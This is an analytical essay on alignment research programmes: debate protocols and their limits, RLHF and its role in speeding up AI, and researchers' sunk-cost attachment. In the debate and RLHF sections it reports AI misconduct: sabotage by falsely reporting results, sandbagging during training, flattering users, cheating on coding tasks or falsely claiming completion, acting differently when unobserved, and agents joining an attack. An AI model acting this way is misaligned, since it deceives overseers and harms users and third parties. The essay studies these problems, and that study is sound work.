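The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him using correct answers that nobody would have in practice, so training might not find him. Their bound on the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so a practical debate would have to split a 100-step argument into a few parts at a time.

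In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclosed that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had been wrong because of how they had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

### The limit that theorists found in 2026

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Under these rules, Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in them. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

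If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of picking a false subclaim. With 99 subclaims per round, three rounds and a ρ of 4, he catches her in at least one debate out of 64 on average. About 190 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking everything would mean checking 970,299 items. But if only 50 of 99 studies supported Alice's claim, one bad study would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

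Li and colleagues also proved that no rules of this general kind can do substantially better if the protocol's only information about human judgement comes from people's answers to questions. The number of questions has to grow roughly as ρ^d. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar conclusion from their experiments six years earlier, that people can trust long arguments only if the arguments are robust.

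### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its four authors, including Irving, were all at the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

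The developer would have to defend four claims. The first is that training has reached a point where neither debater can do much better by changing strategy. The second is that, at that point, the system gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases. The third is that continued training keeps this share small while the developer uses the system. The fourth is that the developer can tolerate that many errors, partly because the agent works in a sealed data centre that staff regularly reset.

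Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make this argument convincingly. Nobody knows how to rule out that a model deliberately avoids good strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. The argument also needs debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, which they expected prover-estimator debate to do if stability holds, and human judgements that are reliable enough on the questions that reach people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has since challenged the last assumption, using debates in which the evidence stayed the same but the style of argument varied. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a different worry, that entirely honest debaters could still disclose things in the transcript that they shouldn't.

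### A progressive repair or a protective one

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, proposed a way to judge repairs like these. He accepted that scientists rescue theories from awkward evidence, but he wanted to know whether the rescued theory predicted anything new. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that spot. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs led to new predictions and some of these came true, and degenerating if the repairs only dealt with problems that were already known.

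Debate's supporters can say that their repair predicts something new. An experimenter could compare two sets of questions with the same number of subclaims, one where every subclaim must be true and one where a comfortable majority is enough. If the theory is right about real AI systems, debate should work much better on the second set. The repair also makes the method fail more safely, since it now tends to reject true conclusions where it used to accept false ones. Researchers who only wanted to protect a favourite method would probably not have gone on to prove how little further it can go.

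A critic can reply that the stability assumption excludes exactly the arguments that caused the problem. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had accepted that robust arguments were safe but doubted that there were enough of them. Barnes commented under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, and was "really impressed" by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. A defender replied that it should change the minds of most people who knew of the problem, and that the method's practical value would depend on how much the training cost.

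The experiments so far support the critic. The method failed when researchers first trained language models under prover-estimator rules, on multiple-choice questions about long texts. They didn't think small scale alone explained the failure, and blamed a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions and how gradient descent trains models. Supporters can point out that today's models are poor debaters. Irving says their accuracy decays after a few turns, and he may well be right that experiments on them reveal little about much stronger systems.

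By Lakatos's standard, then, the theory has made progress, but experiments have not yet confirmed it. Nobody seems to have measured the share of important questions that have stable arguments, which is the most useful figure still missing. If it were 80 per cent for the research tasks in the safety case, debate could be valuable despite its gaps, but at 5 per cent the developer would get no answer to most of its questions.

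Lakatos thought scientists could keep working on a degenerating programme, since some recover. Formal models of scientific communities also give some support to letting a few people persist. But Lakatos expected scientists to be honest about the programme's record. A year after the new protocol appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours about the obfuscated arguments problem: "We don't have a good solution to this problem." His new organisation, Resolution, includes debate in a portfolio of research bets, "all of which could fail".

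## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a dispute over whether the method failed

Several researchers who worked on debate had already been developing a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies now use to train most chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. RLHF makes AI systems more useful, but alignment researchers took it up as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and they disagree about whether it has been one. Some critics also say that RLHF sped up a dangerous race, and that the researchers responsible persuaded themselves that the work was justified.

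### How the method works

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. They usually train it first to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then people look at pairs of the model's answers and say which is better. From many such comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Under the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

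1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

so an answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, developers adjust the language model to get high scores. They subtract a penalty so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. On average, the model should maximise

score − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

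The number β sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, equally likely at first, which score 2 and 1. If β is 0.5 and training works perfectly, the model will end up giving the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, it will give that answer almost every time.

The arithmetic is the same if the people comparing answers were wrong. If the answer that scores 2 is false but confidently worded, and it fooled them, training raises how often the model gives it from 50 to 88 per cent.

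Supporters of the method knew this. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on it from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, rate a model's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the model to take the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps to be unworkable, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct.

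Around 2018, researchers' three main ideas for the next step were debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, many copies of a model that imitates a person would work together on questions too hard for one person. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike proposed, AI systems would help people judge other AI systems. All three relied on training models with human judgements, so it made sense to get that working first.

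### From safety research to ChatGPT

*What just happened?* traces how the method got into products. Its author, Richard Ngo, worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. Researchers first used human feedback to teach AI agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models. This work led to InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many.

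The result is weaker evidence for RLHF than it looks, because the small model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. If the large one had gone through neither step, the comparison can't show which of them helped. Ngo says the large model did have supervised fine-tuning, but he added those words to a sentence in which OpenAI just called it GPT-3. Beth Barnes pointed out that OpenAI had also trained the small model on its labellers' preferences, so the model probably fitted them too closely. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, then agreed that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

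By 2021, OpenAI was also working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo says that John Schulman, who led the work, argued that it was an alignment project because models that could look things up would be more honest. This persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join, including Jacob Hilton. Someone who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

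DeepMind and Anthropic also trained chatbots this way, and at both companies people who worked on alignment led the effort. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted that anything so easy would work but came to think that a real chatbot needed RLHF. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

### How much it sped up AI

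Christiano argued that his work on RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He wrote that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that RLHF was not yet very important to what companies earned. He said it would become more important, but that other people would certainly have adopted it by then. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to make AI more capable, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small. He didn't claim that all RLHF research was good for alignment. According to AXRP's interview with him, he had eventually run OpenAI's language model alignment team, so he was defending his own work.

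Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano asked him to estimate total AI investment worldwide, and Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. That made the extra money 2 to 5 per cent of the total, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano estimated that this would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks.

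Habryka replied that this money would be three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. That would raise the estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. After seeing the UBS estimate, he raised his own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%.

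By then Christiano and Habryka mostly disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that Schulman's team would have built something equally good anyway. Habryka doubted that Schulman was a fair comparison, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI.

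Two OpenAI models allow a rough test of how much reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and it trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But one commenter noted that some people also call the first kind of training RLHF, because it depends on human ratings. Two people could therefore agree about how the models were trained and how well they performed, but disagree about how much RLHF mattered.

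Habryka's stronger evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in February 2023, which was aggressive towards some users. He thought it showed what a company got if it used the next best method, and Ngo made the same argument in 2026. But Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Christiano's estimate also covers only one product. A reader commenting under *What just happened?* thought Ngo overrated motivated reasoning, but still estimated that the AI safety community as a whole had sped up AI by as much as two to four years. That estimate includes the effect of building bigger language models, which some safety researchers also promoted. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed that strategy inside OpenAI.

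### What human feedback secures in current models

Supporters of RLHF can weigh the good behaviour of the models it helped produce against any harm from speeding up AI. In April 2025, however, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter its users. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users had rewarded answers that they wouldn't have wanted on reflection.

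Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, gave a more favourable account in August 2026. He argued that current models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't because they refrain from it, with some help from safeguards. It's unclear how much credit RLHF deserves for this. Marks noted that many people think models refrain mainly because they pick up human-like characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects one of them. Developers have also added feedback from other AI systems, which makes the contribution of human feedback harder to isolate.

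The same mixture of methods makes it hard to blame RLHF alone when models behave badly, but their failures still show what current training leaves unsolved. Bowkis and colleagues report that leading models often cheated on impossible coding tasks or claimed to have finished them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers weakened its sense that it was being tested. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities.

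So training with human feedback seems to work best where people can see what a model is doing and recognise whether it is good. Christiano had expected trouble where they can't, and these failures alone don't show that he was wrong to start with RLHF.

The lack of a successor is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument. *What just happened?* claims that the next step has, roughly speaking, never come. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising stronger systems, and neither went very far. In an earlier comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said the argument he found most compelling against his work's impact was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3. Debate has acquired better theory since then, but little experimental support. RLHF has succeeded as a way to train models, but it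 hasn't yet led to the working successor its supporters hoped for.

### Arguments that can justify anything

Ngo objects to how researchers reasoned about speeding up AI, though he isn't confident that doing so was bad for the world. They had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities. In his view, they then helped three companies do the opposite while finding reasons to think it was for the best.

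Christiano's main example is the "overhang". Today's computers might be able to run much more capable AI than people know how to build. If researchers hold back, that unused potential grows and someone may later use it all at once, so making some of the progress now could be safer. He used this argument to defend RLHF, writing that avoiding the method would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then to faster, more abrupt change.

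Ngo replies that people applied the argument to whatever they wanted to speed up. Some applied it to investment and others to better algorithms, and each assumed that something else would stay scarce and slow AI down later. If safety researchers find a reason to speed up every ingredient, none will be scarce enough to slow AI down. He compares them to investors who know the market is in a bubble but are sure they will sell in time.

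A defender answered that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Nobody denied that working on AI now would bring dangerous systems sooner. But if AI reaches a given level earlier, there will be fewer chips at that point, so progress from there should be slower. People would then have more months to study nearly dangerous models, when alignment research may be most useful. The defender admitted that impressive AI can also attract money for more chips, which would undo some of the benefit. The argument is coherent, but without an estimate of the months lost and gained, people can use it to justify almost any decision to go faster.

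Ngo also thinks some of the arguments were insincere. Researchers said that language models were a safer path than systems built around reinforcement learning, then added reinforcement learning to language models at all three companies. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because someone could honestly fear reinforcement learning in general and still accept a small amount of it, and RLHF with a large β keeps a model close to where it started.

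His most direct evidence is about himself. He writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the alignment community's reluctance to challenge powerful companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, described how this might happen to sincere people. In his account, their beliefs shift gradually until the rewarding job seems harmless or even helpful, so they never knowingly agree to help destroy the world for a large salary. If he is right, a researcher's sincerity is weak evidence that their reasoning was sound.

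### Tractable problems and important ones

In a 2024 postmortem, John Wentworth argued that alignment researchers had drifted from the problems that matter towards problems on which they could make visible progress. His argument would apply even if no one had wanted money or status. RLHF fits his description well. Researchers could measure whether people preferred the new answers, and the preference rate rose. They had no such measure for the harder problem of judging an action whose consequences nobody understands.

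A commenter under *What just happened?* argued that companies will eventually fix visible faults in their products because they have to, so solving those problems early gains little. On this view, researchers should spend their time on problems that companies would ignore. If this is right, even a perfectly honest researcher could waste a career on RLHF.

Marks gave the best reply for RLHF, which was that researchers needed a simpler method as a baseline. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they wouldn't have known whether the arguments helped or only the human ratings did. DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports him, since the team learned most when it compared the autoencoders with a simple probe. Marks also thought that Ngo overrated people's ability to recognise progress by argument alone, and that practical uses help researchers find out which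 insights are real.

This justifies building RLHF once and testing it carefully. It gives much less reason for safety researchers at three companies to keep improving it.

An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised also objected to his postmortem, calling blanket dismissals of mainstream work unfair and uninformed. Hilton had defended popular methods in an earlier discussion about why alignment researchers with ambitious ideas so rarely work together. He wrote that when someone has pursued a direction for years without persuading anyone else to join, one possible explanation is that the direction isn't very productive. He expected promising directions to gain support at least gradually, and made no strong claim about any particular agenda.

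Hilton is probably right that a lone researcher should worry about this. But it is a poor way to compare RLHF with abstract theory, because RLHF also attracted people by producing chatbots that companies could sell. A correct theory that earned nothing today would have fewer supporters, even if it helped align future systems.

### What would show motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means letting what you want to be true influence which arguments you accept. It is hard to prove because honest people also make bad arguments, and sometimes benefit from the good arguments they make. A critic needs evidence that would be surprising if the researcher were honestly mistaken or saw the facts differently. For example, a researcher might keep the same conclusion while the reasons for it keep changing, or reject an argument they used to accept once it supports a rival's work.

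Ngo's best evidence against Christiano is what Christiano left out of his defence. According to *What just happened?*, the original version didn't mention ChatGPT, although Christiano published it less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Ngo also complains that it ignored the InstructGPT comparison. These are odd omissions from an assessment of RLHF's effects. But when Habryka raised ChatGPT, Christiano discussed it at length, gave figures that others could challenge, and admitted that the follow-up methods had disappointed. An honest researcher should respond this way, though someone protecting a conclusion could have done the same.

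A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small alignment theory organisation, which is surprising if they mainly wanted influence. Ngo replied that people have less to gain after a few years at an AI company, so their leaving isn't very inconsistent with his account. He may be right, but if his account fits both researchers who stay and those who leave, neither choice is evidence for it.

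Opinions given at the time by people with nothing to gain are more helpful. Readers told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no stake in OpenAI's success, had praised an early paper in which researchers trained models to summarise text using human feedback. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much. Ngo said this surprised him and moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

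WebGPT is less defensible. A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling everyone involved that the argument about honesty was obviously not a good reason to do the project. If that memory is accurate, they heard the objection and went ahead. They may have sincerely disagreed, but it would be harder for them to say that nobody could have known.

A reader named Lukas asked Ngo what would prove his case, and suggested two standards. Ngo could show that any fair accounting would have found more harm than benefit, or that the arguments were so bad or inconsistent that rationalisation explained them better than an honest attempt to work things out. Lukas wasn't convinced that Christiano's defence was bad enough to meet the second standard. Ngo said he couldn't meet the first, because it depends on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. He suggested that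 the community should treat such guesses as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising an employer.

Lukas thought this would rule out too many good plans and require too much conformity. The rule would also make Christiano lose the argument without any new evidence about what he was thinking. Ngo himself relies on the same kind of guess when he predicts that communities that reward people for turning down power will achieve more in the long run.

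He has shown that researchers had strong incentives to fool themselves and that he fooled himself, but not that Christiano did, though Christiano's defenders can't rule it out.

### The critics' own commitments

The critics have favourite methods too. Wentworth does the kind of theoretical research that he thinks the field neglects. Ngo now works on agent foundations, MIRI's older line of research, and says he is writing his history largely to persuade talented people to do more foundational work. He believes that a few researchers there are making very important progress but finds it hard to explain why to outsiders. He also says he now understands why the wider field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough. He may be right, but someone whose theory was making no progress could say the same things.

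Ngo has been fairly open about this, telling readers that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make them more sceptical of him and his advice. He had also accused Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on scaling up language models, of being unwilling to hold back a paper that would speed up AI. This mistaken accusation supported his thesis, as one would expect if he too reasons towards what he already believes, but he publicly retracted it when readers showed him evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months.

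Ngo wants researchers to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. If Christiano had written down in 2017 when he expected RLHF's successors to work and how capable the models would have to be, readers could now compare his forecast with what happened. Ngo has partly done this for his own focus, agent foundations. He says he will reconsider it if he hasn't made significant progress by the end of the year, but he hasn't said what would count as significant.

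## Why researchers hold on: the five cases and the studies of commitment

Supporters of four of the five methods have said publicly that their method disappointed them. Supporters and critics of the fifth, RLHF, still disagree about whether it failed.

| Method | Began | First public admission | What prompted it | Who judged | What they blamed | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | 2017 | December 2020 | Slow progress and fading hope, without a test | Two of MIRI's leaders | Execution, difficulty or theory (they couldn't say which) | Some left and some tried a rescue; MIRI later turned to policy |
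| Redwood's injury classifier | 2021 | 2022, in replies to readers and then in a full correction | Readers' questions and further failures | The team | Too few updates, poorly chosen attacks and an unsuitable task | Simpler tasks, then largely AI control |
| SAEs at Google DeepMind | By early 2024 | March 2025 | Losing to a linear probe, and other groups' poor results | The team | Flaws that might be fixable, and later its own measure of progress | Interpretability work judged by proxy tasks |
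| Debate | 2018 | 2020 | Experiments with human debaters | Researchers working on debate | Arguments whose flaw neither side could find | Barnes and Christiano moved to other work; Irving stayed to repair it |
| RLHF | 2017 | None for the method itself; Christiano conceded in 2023 that most planned successors had disappointed | Critics' questions | Supporters and critics, who disagree | Critics blame incentives and motivated reasoning | Christiano and Hilton left OpenAI; companies still use RLHF |

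In the first four cases, the people who built the method, or their close colleagues, concluded that it had failed. Redwood and DeepMind took about a year to do so, and MIRI took three. Five cases are too few to establish why, but Redwood and DeepMind may have been quicker because they ran experiments that could visibly go wrong, while MIRI's leaders relied mostly on their own sense of progress.

None of the four groups concluded that the basic idea was simply wrong. We can't tell from this whether they were attached to the idea, because honest researchers would also stop short of that conclusion after an inconclusive test.

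### The failures nobody writes up

The cases in the table are a poor guide to how alignment researchers usually behave, because a team that never admits failure doesn't write a retrospective. Its last paper reports encouraging results, its members find other jobs, and nobody can later compare the results they hoped for with the results they got.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teams have seen their methods fail, and that 80 are attached to their methods and 20 are not. Half of the unattached teams publish a frank account, but only one in 20 of the attached teams does. Readers will find 14 accounts, ten of them by unattached teams, and may conclude that about 70 per cent of all teams are unattached, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

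The RLHF case has the opposite problem. It is in the table because critics accused the method's supporters of fooling themselves, and critics are more likely to pick cases where people look attached. Neither kind of case is much evidence of how common attachment is.

Smaller failures are documented even less often. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* lists as a mistake the 453 hours its writer put into one risky project over 10 to 12 months, a figure that most people in his position never publish.

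The best evidence about unpublished doubts comes from other sciences. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), Julia Rohrer and colleagues reported on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain why they no longer believed one of their own published findings. Contributors had to identify a problem with the study's theory or methods and take responsibility for it. The project published 13 statements. In a separate survey of 316 researchers from various fields, 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but fewer than one in five of them had said so publicly.

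The survey can't give a precise rate, because people with something to confess may have been more likely to answer. But if it is even roughly right, scientists often change their minds without telling anyone. So a team's silence is weak evidence that its members are still attached to the method, because they may have given up on it years ago and seen no benefit in saying so.

Redwood fits this study best, since Ziegler's team withdrew a claim about its own results and explained which of its choices were mistakes. MIRI fits less well, because it had published no finding from the 2017 programme that it could withdraw. Christiano's defence of RLHF doesn't fit at all, because he still believed his main claim, whether or not it was right.

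### Money spent and decisions made

Researchers who stay with a failing method often have both good and bad reasons, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. Psychologists can separate them in an experiment by keeping the good reasons the same and changing only how much people have already invested.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had spent $9 million and the project was 90 per cent complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 people, 41 (85 per cent) said they would spend the last $1 million to finish. Another group were asked whether they would spend $1 million on the same inferior plane when there had been no earlier spending on it, and only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) said yes.

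Both groups were deciding whether to pay $1 million for a plane that would be worse than its competitor. The first group's earlier spending hadn't reduced that cost, so it gave them no good reason to continue. Yet they were five times as likely as the second group to pay.

Arkes and Blumer also randomly charged 60 buyers of theatre season tickets either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 of the five plays, and people with either discount went to about 3.3. In the second half there was no clear difference, so the effect wore off within months. If researchers' regret over what they have spent fades like this, it doesn't explain well why someone would work on one method for decades, unless they keep spending and so renew the regret.

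Barry Staw had studied a slightly different cause in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play the financial vice-president of a struggling company. Half chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the other half learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told some students in each group that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

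| Average given to the division that received the first $10 million | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Student had made the first choice | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else had made the first choice | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

In Staw's study, students gave the most money to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. Staw thought they were trying to justify their first decision. Giving a failing division more money isn't necessarily foolish, since it may need more, but that was equally true for the students who had inherited someone else's choice, and they gave less.

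*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, combined more than three decades of research on escalation. It found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility for the first decision tend to make people commit more. Features of the project and the organisation also matter, among many other influences, so a researcher may escalate for several reasons at once. Much of this research resembles Staw's, in which people make one or two decisions about an imaginary company. Alignment researchers make such decisions over years, among colleagues who argue back, and can learn new things about a method by continuing with it.

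MIRI's hiring plan of December 2019 looks most like Staw's experiment, since MIRI's leaders meant to expand a disappointing programme they had chosen themselves. But they gave up the programme within a year. DeepMind's team looks like the opposite of Staw's students. Although it had built SAEs itself, it looked for a task where they ought to outperform other methods, and moved on when they did worse.

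Debate gives mixed evidence. Irving, an inventor of the method, has worked on it for eight years, while Barnes, whom he hired to test it, left. This fits Staw's results, but Christiano, another of the inventors, also left.

### Attachment among good scientists

The planned spending in these experiments was imaginary, as were the company and its divisions, so participants had no reason to love the division they chose to fund. Chamberlin thought that scientists do love their theories, and Ian Mitroff found something similar when he asked scientists about each other.

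In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff reported repeated interviews, over more than three years, with 42 scientists who studied the Moon during the Apollo missions. During that time, astronauts were bringing back rocks that could confirm or refute the scientists' long-held theories. Mitroff asked the scientists which of their colleagues were most committed to their own hypotheses and least likely to give them up. They named three people far more often than any others, and also considered those three among the most outstanding scientists in the programme.

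The scientists Mitroff interviewed rejected the idea that good researchers are emotionally disinterested. Many thought commitment was useful because someone has to develop and defend an idea before the evidence is in, and few people will do years of tedious work on a hypothesis they don't care about.

The study counts against treating emotional commitment as a sign of a bad researcher and avoiding funding people who show it. But it doesn't show that attachment made the three better scientists. They might have succeeded in spite of it, or their success might have made them stubborn. Famous people's opinions are also better known, so colleagues asked to name someone stubborn would tend to think of them first.

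Of the five cases, DeepMind's work on SAEs shows the clearest sign of emotion, because the team admitted a bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. It still moved on quickly, so such a preference need not stop researchers from changing direction. In his own accounts, Irving discusses debate's prospects and lists it as one of several bets that could fail. These accounts don't give much support for comparing him to the moon scientists, even though he is an able researcher defending an idea he helped to invent.

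### What a new direction costs a career

Researchers may lose a great deal by leaving a method, even if they feel no affection for it. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) measured this loss using 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.8 million patents.

For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited in papers from the previous three years. The size of the pivot is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two lists. The pivot is 0 if the author cited the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if every journal was new. For example, suppose half of a chemist's earlier references were to journal A and half to journal B. If her new paper divides its references equally between A and a new journal, C, the pivot is 0.5.

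They then checked whether each paper was a "hit", meaning among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. For patents, the hit rate fell from 8.0 to 3.8 per cent.

Weaker researchers might change direction more often, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than her other work, and her largest were 1.8 points less likely. This gap of 3.9 points is most of the 5.2-point gap in the raw comparison.

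They also asked whether researchers who move into a new area are penalised mainly because their new audience doesn't know them. Among papers that the same person published in the same journal, the penalty was about 28 per cent less steep, so reputation may explain some of it. The rest seems to have more to do with knowledge, because researchers who made large pivots combined ideas in unusual ways but drew less on the combinations that experts in the new area already knew to be useful.

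The most relevant result for a researcher whose method has just failed is that the penalty applied even to people with an excellent reason to move. Hill and colleagues looked at events that revealed earlier research to be wrong or unreliable, and found that researchers made unusually large pivots afterwards and still incurred the penalty. The same was true of scientists who began studying COVID-19, whose papers in 2020 had a median pivot of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers.

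The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the study, praised its data. But the reviewer thought that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and that fields might be a better basis than journals. Timing matters a lot here because someone's first paper in a new area might be weak and her fifth excellent, but by the fifth she has a record in that area, so that paper no longer counts as a pivot.

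Hill and colleagues had partly answered the point about journals by repeating their analysis with broader field codes, which gave similar results. They had also looked at patents. The papers with the largest pivots were 43 per cent less likely than those with the smallest to be cited in a later patent, and patents with the largest pivots were worth 29 per cent less, judging by how the company's share price moved. None of this measures whether a piece of research made anything safer, and an alignment researcher could choose the better problem and still write a paper that few people cite.

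The five cases involved pivots of very different sizes. When MIRI turned from mathematics to policy, its staff had to learn a new subject and find a new audience, so they probably faced close to the full penalty. DeepMind's researchers mostly changed tools within interpretability. They could keep citing the same conferences, so Hill's measure would probably show hardly any pivot. The small size of the change may help explain why the DeepMind team could change direction so quickly, although MIRI made its bigger change despite the penalty.

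The penalty also gives Abram Demski a sensible reason to continue with agent foundations after MIRI stopped paying him. He had spent years learning a kind of mathematics that few employers want. But staying didn't solve his career problem either, because hardly anyone was funding the work.

### When reluctance to switch is sensible

Skill comes from past effort, so to an outsider, someone protecting a hard-won skill looks much like someone who can't let go of the effort. But a skill can make future work better. Arkes and Blumer removed that possibility from their experiment by giving both groups the same remaining cost, though it is usually present in research.

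Karl gave his failing lie detector a 10 per cent chance of working and his colleague's approach 25 per cent. If the 25 per cent was his colleague's chance of success, Karl has forgotten that he would be a beginner. In Hill's comparison of papers by the same person, small pivots were hits about 7.1 per cent of the time and large ones 3.2 per cent, less than half as often. A similar drop would cut Karl's chance from 25 per cent to about 11. He would then have little reason to switch, and a friend who told him to ignore his sunk costs and switch would be giving him bad advice. If the new approach used most of his old skills, though, his chance would stay close to 25 per cent and he should switch.

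This calculation treats citation rates as if they were chances of success, so the 11 per cent is not a serious estimate. But it shows that a researcher needs to ask how much of the skill is still useful in the new work, and how long it would take to replace the rest.

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* makes a related point in favour of the work its writer was leaving. The writer compares reverse-engineering a network to studying every gene in the human genome, which takes a lot of work at first but makes each later use relatively easy. That is a good reason to keep working with the tools if there will be many more uses, but not if people mention those uses only to make the earlier work seem worthwhile.

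DeepMind's researchers could keep what they had learned about SAEs when they pivoted. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda still calls SAEs "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses. Researchers lose less in a pivot when they can keep using the old method for the jobs it does well.

A team could get some idea of its own attachment by borrowing from Staw and imagining a newcomer who inherited all its skills, software and staff but hadn't chosen the method. If the newcomer would continue, the team has a good reason to continue too, but if not, the team may be defending its original decision. The test is limited because the team may imagine a newcomer who agrees with it.

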